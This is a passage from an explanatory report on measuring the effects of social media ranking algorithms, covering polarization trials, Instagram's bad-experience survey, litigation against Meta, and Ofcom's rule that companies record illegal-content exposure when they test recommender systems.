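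A company considering Add News would have to weigh a 0.044 SD improvement in polarization against a 0.068 SD loss in user experience. The change is worthwhile only if the company values a standard deviation of polarization at more than about one and a half times a standard deviation of user experience, and no trial can determine how it should value them. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic partly avoids this problem because it lowered polarization without a significant decline in reported experiences. It would be the obvious candidate for another trial, although the best result among five options is often partly due to chance.

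### Effects that spread between users

In all of these trials, most of the people whose posts the participants read kept their ordinary feeds. A launch changes everyone's feed at once, and users then influence each other. Suppose a ranking changes a person's polarization directly by d, and each person also takes on a fraction s of the average change among the people they read. If everyone gets the ranking, the total change a equals d + s × a, so:

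a = d / (1 − s)

A trial that changes the recommender for only a few scattered users measures d. If d is 0.027 SD and s is 0.5, a launch would reduce polarization by 0.054 SD, twice the trial's estimate. If s is 0.8, the reduction would be 0.135 SD. Nobody has measured s for a real platform. The Challenge's researchers cite experiments in which less polarized people later liked and shared less polarizing posts, which suggests that s is above zero.

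People who post for a large audience may change their behavior more than ordinary users. A politician has a reason to write differently if a new ranking halves the reach of their angriest posts, but not if only a few thousand readers see that ranking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) makes this point about Meta's trial of a chronological feed.

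The Challenge's organisers expect these reactions to strengthen the benefits of their rankings, but the reactions could also weaken those benefits. Once a platform rewards posts that sound compassionate and curious, some politicians will learn to attack their opponents in that tone, and the software may not detect these attacks.

A platform could capture some of these effects by assigning whole regions or groups of friends to a new ranking. It would then have far fewer independent units to compare, so its estimates would be much less precise. To see how creators respond, it would need to change the feeds of most of their audience and wait for the creators to adapt.

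### Who decides that people should be less polarized?

Most people would agree that a feed shouldn't make users anxious, but it is less obvious that it should make them like their political opponents more. Someone who thinks the other party threatens their rights may think their hostility is justified, and may not see cooler feelings towards their own party as an improvement. The Challenge's researchers acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift such attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions, but say that disagreement is a normal part of democracy and that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it.

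One reason for reducing affective polarization is that polarization may weaken support for democratic rules and lead to violence. The researchers note that scholars disagree about this link, and in their own trial, polarization fell but support for partisan violence did not. If violence is the main concern, affective polarization is only a proxy for it and has the same risks as other proxies.

Leaving the existing ranking alone is not neutral. X's algorithm made some users' opinions more conservative, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. Giving loud accounts less reach, as the third Bluesky feed does, is also a judgment about what public debate should look like, although Brady described that feed as a way to avoid judging content.

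Monitoring political attitudes is easier to defend than trying to change them. If a company finds that a new ranking moves opinions towards one party, it can investigate without deciding which opinions are correct. But it takes on a political role if it tunes its feed until people hold the attitudes it prefers, and its users have little way of knowing. Meta's emergency measures show how private such decisions can be, since the public still has no full list of what the measures did.

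Users could also choose these feeds themselves. Members of the Challenge's team are building GreenEarth, open-source recommender software that would let people on Bluesky and related apps do so. Giving users the choice largely removes the objection that a company is manipulating them. But few people change their settings, and those most hostile to the other party may be the least likely to ask for a feed that reduces hostility.

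### The trials compared

The last column shows what a team would probably have decided if it had seen only the engagement results.

| Trial | People and length | Engagement | Attitudes | Decision by engagement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | Volunteers from a pool of nearly 200,000; 3 months | Time spent −20% and −10% | Polarization changed by less than 0.03 SD | Keep ranking |
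| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched on | 1,206; 7 weeks | +0.14 SD | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative; polarization unchanged | Launch ranking |
| Gauthier and colleagues: ranking switched off | 3,759; 7 weeks | −0.06 SD, not significant | No significant change | Keep ranking |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer polarizing posts | 727; 10 days | No significant change | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer | No reason to launch |
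| Piccardi and colleagues: more polarizing posts | 529; 10 days | No significant change | Other party rated 2.5 degrees colder | No reason to object |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*: five rankings, averaged | 9,386; 6 months | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Polarization −0.027 SD | Reject on Facebook and Reddit, launch on X |

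## Audits, user surveys and internal documents about live systems

People who can't change a feed can still record what it shows, survey its users or read the company's documents about it. These methods usually give weaker evidence of cause than a trial, because they don't randomly assign users to different systems. But they cover ordinary use of the service and sometimes reveal results that a company chose not to publish.

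### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the platform became X, for the audit in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranked timeline would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether it was hostile towards a political group and reported how it made them feel about each side.

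The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
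| Reader's wish to see similar tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked timeline's tweets overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the other timeline. Each person rated tweets from both timelines, so differences between users can't explain these results. Twitter's own trials had found that ranking increases time spent. A company that looked only at time spent and one average survey score would therefore have kept the ranking without noticing that it chose political tweets people didn't want.

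Twitter's long-running holdout seems to show the opposite, since abusive tweets made up a larger share of the chronological timeline. Both results can be right, because an attack on a political party need not be abusive, and Twitter may have filtered out abuse without filtering out political hostility.

The audit measured reactions to single tweets, so it doesn't show that the ranking changed anyone's lasting opinion of the other party. The later trial on X found no effect on affective polarization after seven weeks. The audit's participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national election survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%).

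The chronological timeline is an imperfect baseline too, because ranking influences whom people follow and what authors write. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking's long-run effects on content may therefore be larger than the differences they measured. Like the companies' own comparisons with chronological feeds, the audit couldn't separate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement from the effects of other adjustments.

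### Ranking by what people said they wanted

The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked timeline, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about equally common in both timelines. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the timelines. Ranking by survey answers might therefore give people a more pleasant feed by showing them less criticism of their own side.

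A small change to the method largely avoided this. Suppose someone wants six of the twenty tweets, is indifferent to nine and doesn't want five. A ten-tweet timeline includes the six they want and four of the nine. When the researchers broke such ties by choosing the least hostile tweets instead of choosing at random, hostile content fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side.

Twitter's ranking had selected about half of the available tweets, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose from. A platform could choose from many more tweets, but it would also have to predict most people's answers, and those predictions are often poor.

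### Tracking experiences across platforms

The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, uses the same questions for each platform so that researchers can compare them. It is based on repeated surveys of a nationally representative group of 1,965 people and covers the same four experiences as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, including meaningful connection and content that seemed bad for the world.

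In *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, which uses data up to January 2025, Motyl found that social media use was falling, bad experiences were mostly holding steady, and positive experiences were becoming more common on some platforms.

The companies don't choose the survey's questions or control its publication. But the sample is small for studying any one platform. If a fifth of the respondents use a service and a quarter of those report a bad experience, the margin of error on that quarter is about ±4 percentage points. Most ranking changes would have much smaller effects than that.

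The index's results, like those of companies' own surveys, can improve just because unhappy people leave. Researchers can check for this because the index tracks the same people over time, but they can't tell which product change, if any, caused a trend.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

Instagram ran a much larger survey, BEEF ("Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework"), between 27 June and 8 July 2021. Instagram asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of problem, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Arturo Béjar, who helped oversee the survey, later testified against Meta.

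In slides that became a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) reported that 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one problem in the past seven days. The figure was 54.1% for ages 13 to 15, 57.3% for ages 16 and 17, and 31.2% for ages 45 and over.

Each person answered questions about only five of the 22 problems, chosen at random, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must have been higher than 51.6%. But 51.6% is not the share of users who were harmed, because the list included problems such as seeing too many advertisements, having the app crash and getting too few views on a post.

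The answers to individual questions are more informative. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts. In the same age group, 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls had been bullied. California Insider reported that 60% of users in a 2021 internal survey had been bullied in the past week, but that figure is inconsistent with this exhibit.

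Unlike most surveys of live systems, Instagram's BEEF survey included a holdout group that had not received certain teams' changes in the first half of 2021. Users with the changes reported seeing fewer violent or disturbing images and having less trouble posting, but more concerns about data privacy. Instagram chose the sample size to detect differences of one percentage point. For a problem that affects 10% of users, the usual formula gives about 14,000 answers per group, or about 62,000 people per group if each person answers five of 22 questions.

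For problems that no team was working on, however, Instagram surveyed only users who had the changes. The company therefore couldn't tell from this survey whether the changes had made those problems worse.

### Why users report more harm than companies count

In its public report for the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram. In BEEF, 31.1% of people aged 22 to 26 said they had seen somebody being bullied on Instagram in the past week. Béjar argued that gaps like this meant Meta's definitions were flawed, according to an article on the website afridaynews (2023).

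Much of the gap could exist even if everyone agreed on a definition. If 0.055% of views are of bullying, spread evenly across users who each see 200 posts a day, the share who see at least one such post in a week is:

1 − (1 − 0.00055)^1400 ≈ 54%

This is higher than the survey result, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Bullying may be concentrated among fewer users, and people may forget some of what they see or not consider it bullying.

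For other problems, the two kinds of measure cover different things. Of the Instagram users who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% had received them in private messages. A count of rule-breaking posts would not include those messages. Even if Instagram had removed every unwanted advance made elsewhere, the users who received them would still have been affected.

BEEF's bullying questions included being insulted or left out, which don't necessarily break a platform's rules. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, objected that the survey covered users worldwide and had not precisely defined unwanted advances. His objection is a fair reason not to treat each "yes" as a confirmed offence. But vague wording matters less when a company compares two randomly chosen groups who answer the same question, because it should affect both groups about equally.

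### How companies judged their safety tools

Court exhibits and testimony can show what a company does with survey answers, which the surveys themselves don't. Lawyers select this evidence to support one side, though, and a single employee may not know why managers made a decision.

Instagram's "Take a Break" feature prompts people to pause after a long session. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that George Volichenko, a data scientist on the app's teen wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, testified that only 0.165% of teenagers had turned it on. An internal document described by Michigan Public (2026) put use at 1.8% at one point. The two figures may cover different dates or groups, but both are very low.

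The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports testimony that someone at Instagram proposed turning the reminder on for everyone, and that the company rejected the idea because it would have hurt its core metrics. MLex (2026) quotes Volichenko as testifying that several levels of leadership would have had to "explain why they are kind of tanking these metrics".

A break reminder is supposed to make people use the app less. By Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning, a large fall in use could mean that many people had been staying on the app out of impulse. Béjar testified that Meta rewarded employees for results such as daily active users and "meaningful social interactions", according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). If he is right, the same fall would have counted as a failure at Instagram, and the team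 had little to gain from an effective reminder.

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". The company turned them on by default for teenagers in late 2024, which in his view made the low early uptake irrelevant. A lawyer for the states pointed out that the states had already sued by then.

The states also presented evidence that Meta had expected hiding like counts to cut advertising revenue by 1% and had then declined to hide them by default. Meta has long maintained that its trial of hidden likes, which reduced social comparison but did not measurably change wellbeing, was inconclusive. Meta may have both doubted the benefit and disliked the loss of revenue, and the revenue estimate alone doesn't show which mattered more.

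TikTok has a safety tool that prompts teenagers after an hour of use. In 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported that, according to internal documents from Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, one measure of the tool's success was whether media coverage of it improved public trust in TikTok. In the company's tests, teenagers' average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, but the tool could still succeed by the public trust measure.

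### Meta's halted deactivation study

In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). US school districts suing Meta, whose court filings described the results, allege that Meta shut down the research because it had found evidence of harm.

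Stone gave a different explanation, which Legal Reader quotes. He described the study as a pilot for a larger project, designed to overcome "expectation effects". People who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after leaving because they expect to. According to Stone, the pilot did not solve this problem, so Meta did not continue.

Some employees disagreed with the company's view of the results. According to Firstpost, one wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another asked whether Meta risked looking like cigarette makers that hid evidence of harm.

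Stone's objection about expectations is reasonable, because participants always know whether they have left Facebook. It justifies running a better study, but it isn't evidence that leaving had no effect. The larger deactivation trial that Meta employees and academics ran in the same year reduced this problem and still found that wellbeing improved slightly among people who left.

That result makes the direction of Mercury's findings more believable. Meta helped produce it, which is evidence against any claim that the company suppressed all research of this kind. Neither point shows why managers stopped Mercury, and the school districts' account remains an allegation.

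### What the courts have decided

A New Mexico jury found against Meta in March 2026, and a Los Angeles jury found against both Meta and YouTube the next day (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The New Mexico case led to a judgment of nearly $1 billion that August, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

In the Los Angeles case, a young woman said she had become addicted as a child to the services of Meta and Google, YouTube's owner. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. The jury found Meta and Google liable for harming her mental health. A judge then refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies challenged it again in July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*).

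The verdict is a finding about one person, based on the evidence at that trial. It isn't an estimate of the effect on an average user, and it can't show how much of the harm came from the ranking rather than from notifications, visible like counts or other features.

The testimony about "Take a Break" comes from a different case, which California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought to trial in Oakland in August 2026. Meta settled with the attorneys general within ten days, so neither the judge nor the jury decided whether the witnesses were right. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026) reports that a plaintiffs' expert had also faced questions about whether research establishes that social media causes mental health problems in young people.

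The settlement may produce better evidence. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents to check whether the company makes the required changes. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix (2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*) that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta will also share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent, and they may differ from users who refuse.

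### The risk of knowing and the risk of not knowing

In their claims, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and internal messages, which they obtained through the courts. User surveys can be obtained this way only if the company has run them. Platformer reports that Meta sharply reduced internal research and data sharing after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021. Béjar testified that he was left feeling that addiction was "a topic we were not supposed to research".

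An invented example shows when avoiding research saves a company money. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that a feature is harmful, and a study to find out would cost $1 million. If the feature is harmful, the company expects to pay $100 million in damages if it never investigated, $400 million if it knew and did nothing, and nothing if it fixed the problem. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

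| Choice | If a fix costs $50 million | If a fix costs $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Study the feature and fix any harm | 1 + 0.2 × 50 = $11 million | 1 + 0.2 × 150 = $31 million |
| Don't study it | 0.2 × 100 = $20 million | 0.2 × 100 = $20 million |
| Study it but don't fix any harm | 1 + 0.2 × 400 = $81 million | 1 + 0.2 × 400 = $81 million |

The company should run the study if the fix is cheap, but if the fix is expensive, it saves money by not running it. Heavy damages for known harm give the company a strong reason to fix whatever it finds, but also make it more reluctant to run the study.

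Companies cannot always defend themselves by claiming ignorance. The states alleged that Meta's researchers had tried not to find Instagram users under 13, whose data the company could not legally collect without a parent's permission. According to Fortune (2026), Béjar called this approach "don't ask, don't tell". Yet the complaint also cited charts of Instagram's popularity among 11- and 12-year-olds, estimates from age-detection software, and a report to Mark Zuckerberg about four million users under 13. If these allegations are right, Meta knew about these users even though its surveys avoided the question, and the states used that avoidance as evidence against it.

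Measuring a feature's effects can also help a company defend itself. In earlier trials, Meta had cited its "Take a Break" reminder as proof that it had acted to protect teenagers, and its opponents responded with figures showing how few used it. An experiment showing that the reminder reduced excessive use would have been a much better defence.

Volichenko testified that when he pointed out the low uptake, his manager told him not to worry because the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". If managers believe that having a safety team is enough protection, they have little reason to find out whether its tools work. In the example, if damages for harm the company never investigated rose from $100 million to $160 million, not studying the feature would cost $32 million. The study would then be worthwhile even with the expensive fix. A legal duty to measure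 could have the same effect if the penalty for ignoring it were large enough.

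## Rules that require safety measures in trials

Since 2025, Ofcom, the British regulator, has recommended that companies record certain safety figures when they test a change to a recommender system. This measure, ICU E1, is in Ofcom's codes of practice, which describe how companies can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires companies to limit illegal content on their services, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

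Ofcom gave its reasons in *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024). It understood that these tests typically focus on engagement. The Act already requires a new risk assessment before a significant change, but most changes to a ranking are small. Ofcom was concerned that many small changes could together expose users to more illegal content without the company noticing. Google objected that Ofcom was in effect lowering the Act's threshold for a significant change. Ofcom replied that companies also have a separate, continuous duty to manage risk.

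### The counts and the log

The full measure appears in Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2025). It applies to any service, whatever its size, that meets two conditions. The company must test its content recommender system on live users, and the service must be at medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm:

- terrorism
- child sexual abuse material
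- encouraging suicide
- hate
- harassment, stalking, threats and abuse
- drugs
- extreme pornography
- intimate image abuse
- foreign interference

The measure doesn't cover systems that recommend only products, people to connect with or a user's own photos. Within a feed, it covers adjustments such as widening the pool of candidate posts or giving more weight to predicted comments than to predicted shares. Companies don't have to collect the figures for emergency changes or for changes they don't deploy to UK users.

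For each test, the company should record three things, or equivalent figures:

- the number of posts that it identifies as illegal after a complaint made during the test
- the number of times users saw each of those posts (impressions)
- the number of different users who saw each one (reach)

Many companies don't check whether a post is illegal if it already breaks their own rules. Ofcom therefore lets them count rule-breaking posts instead of illegal ones, as long as the rules cover the relevant kinds of illegal content. Companies can also count complaints from users outside the UK.

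The test has to last long enough for complaints to arrive, but Ofcom sets no minimum number of days. The company should then log a description of each version, its figures, and the decision about which version to deploy. Staff who develop and test the recommender system should have access to the log and consult it before making later changes. LinkedIn argued that companies never launch many of the changes they test and should collect the figures only periodically. Ofcom answered that engineers can also learn from a rejected version which kinds of change spread illegal content.

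In an invented example, a platform gives 500,000 users a new ranking for four weeks and compares them with 500,000 users who keep the old one. Clicks rise by 1%. After complaints, reviewers identify three posts as illegal.

| | Old ranking: impressions | Old ranking: reach | New ranking: impressions | New ranking: reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 13,000 | 10,500 |
| Post 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 4,800 |
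| Post 3 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Total impressions | 20,000 | | 30,000 | |

Views of the three posts rose by half. Based on the reach figures, people who saw Post 3 saw it an average of 2.5 times under the new ranking, up from 1.2. The company can't add up the reach of the three posts, because some users may have seen more than one.

Post 3 accounts for 7,000 of the 10,000 extra views, so the result depends heavily on how that post happened to spread. The measure has no rule for deciding whether such a difference is due to chance. The totals also mislead if the groups differ in size. Some companies use "multi-arm bandit" tests, in which software gradually moves users to whichever version gets the most clicks. If 80% of all views came from the new ranking, it would produce four times as many illegal impressions as the old one even if both were equally safe. The company would have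 to divide each version's count by that version's total views.

### Illegal posts that nobody reports

A post enters the count only if somebody complains about it. A ranking that shows terrorist propaganda to sympathisers may therefore look safer than one that shows it to people it horrifies.

Suppose 100 illegal posts are in circulation. The old ranking shows each post once to 2,000 people from the general public, and one viewer in 1,000 complains. The new ranking shows each post once to 5,000 people who like such material, and only one in 50,000 complains.

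| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| True views of illegal posts | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Posts identified from the group's own complaints | 86 | 10 |
| Views counted, using the group's own complaints | 173,000 | 48,000 |
| Views counted, using complaints from both groups | 176,000 | 439,000 |

If the company measures each group's exposure using only that group's complaints, the new ranking appears to cut exposure by 72%, when it actually increases it by 150%. Most of this error disappears if the company makes a shared list of the posts that either group complains about and counts views of those posts under both rankings. The wording of ICU E1 allows this because it refers to complaints made during the test without specifying who must make them. But a shared list doesn't help with posts that only sympathisers see. To find those, the company could have raters label a random sample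 of views, which should qualify as an equivalent measure but costs much more.

### A duty to record, not to reject

Ofcom doesn't forbid a company to launch the version that spreads more illegal content. The code requires the company to log its decision but not to explain it, although Ofcom's 2024 statement also mentions an explanation. Under the Act, a company that follows the measures recommended to it counts as complying with the related duties. It could arguably log a 50% rise in views of illegal posts, launch the new ranking to get more clicks, and still comply. The log would make that choice harder to defend later. Similarly, US states have used Meta's internal research against it in court.

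Companies may also meet their duties in another way if they record what they did and why it is sufficient. A company that doesn't test its recommender system on users has nothing to record under ICU E1. Large platforms are unlikely to give up testing to avoid the measure, because they depend on tests to improve their products. This gap matters more for smaller services that change their rankings without testing them.

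The measure also covers only illegal content. Independent trials have found changes in loneliness, anxiety and political hostility that came mostly from legal posts, and a company can follow ICU E1 without asking users about any of these.

### Amendments and enforcement

Ofcom issued the codes on 24 February 2025. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) added a measure for detecting intimate images but didn't change ICU E1. In June 2026, Ofcom published a consolidated draft, *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), that adds serious self-harm to the entry on suicide and leaves the counts and the log unchanged. This draft was not in force when Ofcom published it.

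The government laid further amendments before Parliament on 16 November 2026. They include a measure to protect children from suspected illegal content in their feeds while companies assess it, according to the minister's statement (Murray, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, 2026). Parliament has 40 days to object, so the amendments were not in force in early December. The statement mentions no change to what companies record in trials.

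For children, Ofcom has mostly regulated what feeds show. A major change in the final children's codes of April 2025 was tighter measures on recommender systems (Figueiredo, *Online platforms can expect focus on algorithms under UK child safety codes*, 2025). In March 2026 Ofcom demanded that six large services make their feeds safer and stop testing products on children. It sent large platforms information requests about their algorithms and warned that enforcement could follow (Lewis Silkin, *Tech companies operating in the UK told to make sure their age*, 2026). TikTok and YouTube refused to make significant changes to children's feeds, and Ofcom responded by supervising them more closely (Figueiredo, *TikTok, YouTube face extra scrutiny from UK's Ofcom over child safeguards brushoff*, 2026).

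The demand to stop testing on children could conflict with the aim of ICU E1. If a company leaves teenagers out of its trials but later gives them the new ranking, it won't know how the change affects them until after launch. Five of the six services agreed to notify Ofcom whenever they update their risk assessments (Ofcom, 2026), but a risk assessment is a forecast and can't replace a trial.

No public enforcement case appears to concern the figures that companies record in trials. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reports cases about other duties, including a £950,000 fine for the provider of a suicide forum.

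### Broader proposals and laws

In *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed much broader rules. It wants recommender systems to serve "long-term user value", meaning what people want on reflection and for their future. Platforms would disclose how they measure this value and how they judge the teams that build their feeds. They would also withhold design changes from some users for at least 12 months and publish the combined results, subject to independent audits.

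A holdout of that length could catch a slow reversal like the one in Facebook's trial of quality filters, which a four-week test under ICU E1 would miss. But it wouldn't show which change caused the damage, and a company that defined long-term value as retention would still miss harm that doesn't make people leave.

The European Union's Digital Services Act is already law and covers more kinds of harm than ICU E1. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), its strictest rules apply to platforms that 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the risks of their services at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider effects on elections, children and mental wellbeing, and how their recommender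 systems contribute to the risks. Article 35 lists testing and adapting those systems among the possible remedies.

However, the EU rules don't list outcomes that a company must record in every A/B test, and a company can assess a risk without running a trial. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, give A/B test results as an example of such data. This could reveal many unpublished trials, but researchers can't obtain a wellbeing result from a trial that recorded only clicks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

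A Minnesota law passed in 2024 requires social media platforms to publish descriptions of their experiments on 1,000 or more users. The descriptions must include each experiment's effects on how much people viewed or engaged with content that users consider low quality or that breaks the platform's rules. The law was due to take effect on 1 July 2025, and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued in April 2025 to block it.

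| Rule or proposal | Outcomes covered | Applies to each test? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICU E1 | Views of illegal posts | Yes, with exceptions | Company staff, and Ofcom if it asks |
| *Better Feeds* | Long-term user value and harm | No, to a year or more of changes | The public |
| Digital Services Act | Broad risks to users and society | No | Regulators, auditors, approved researchers, and the public in part |
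| Minnesota's law | Views of low-quality or rule-breaking content | Yes, above 1,000 users | The public |

### Objections to mandatory measures

The cost of compliance worries small services in particular. Smith (2026) notes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that critics complain of the Act's chilling effect on small, low-risk forums. ICU E1 largely avoids this problem because it applies only to risky services that already run tests, and it uses complaints and view counts that they mostly have already. Exempting small services would be risky. The children's charity 5Rights Foundation (2024) told Ofcom that "small is not safe" and that a company should count as large once it has more than 2 million UK users, rather than 7 million.

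Small services can't get useful results from wellbeing surveys at a reasonable cost. If a service with 200,000 users splits them into two groups and 2% answer, it gets 2,000 answers per group. By the earlier formula, that is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.09 SD or more, which is larger than the 0.06 SD effect of leaving Facebook altogether. A platform with 45 million users, roughly the EU's threshold, could survey two groups of 1% each, get 9,000 answers per group at the same response rate, and detect an effect of 0.042 SD. It would therefore make sense to require exposure counts from any risky service that runs tests, but wellbeing surveys only from the largest platforms.

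The privacy objection is that companies would have to collect sensitive data. To calculate reach, a company has to know which accounts saw each illegal post, and a list of people who repeatedly saw extremist videos could do harm if it leaked. But the company has to keep only the totals in the log, so it can delete the names once it has counted them. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) support this approach by suggesting that collecting less data can itself reduce the risks of a large platform. Long wellbeing trials are harder to reconcile with privacy, because the company has to link answers about depression to particular accounts for months. Asking for consent protects users but limits the sample to volunteers.

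Some critics also fear that safety rules lead companies to suppress lawful speech. ICU E1 sets no target and doesn't require anyone to remove or demote a post because of a trial. But a team that wants its log to show few problems could demote whole subjects that attract complaints, such as war reporting. Letting companies count posts that break their own rules adds to this pressure, because many of those posts are legal. A company could reduce the problem by also recording how many lawful posts on the same subjects lost views.

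In the United States, a law that forces companies to publish their results may violate the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Minnesota can argue that the number of people in an experiment is a fact, not an opinion on a contested subject. That argument is weaker for results about "low-quality" content, because someone has to decide what counts as low quality. A confidential log like Ofcom's avoids most of this dispute, but the public can't check it.

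Finally, companies may game any measure that a regulator uses. Making the complaint button harder to find would lower the counts under both rankings, so the comparison between them would still be fair, though less precise. Even without bad faith, a team that runs thousands of tests and prefers the versions with the lowest counts will sometimes pick a ranking that shows illegal posts to people who don't complain, an example of Goodhart's law. An auditor could check for this by choosing a few tests a year without notice, having raters label a random sample of views from each, and comparing the results with the company's log.
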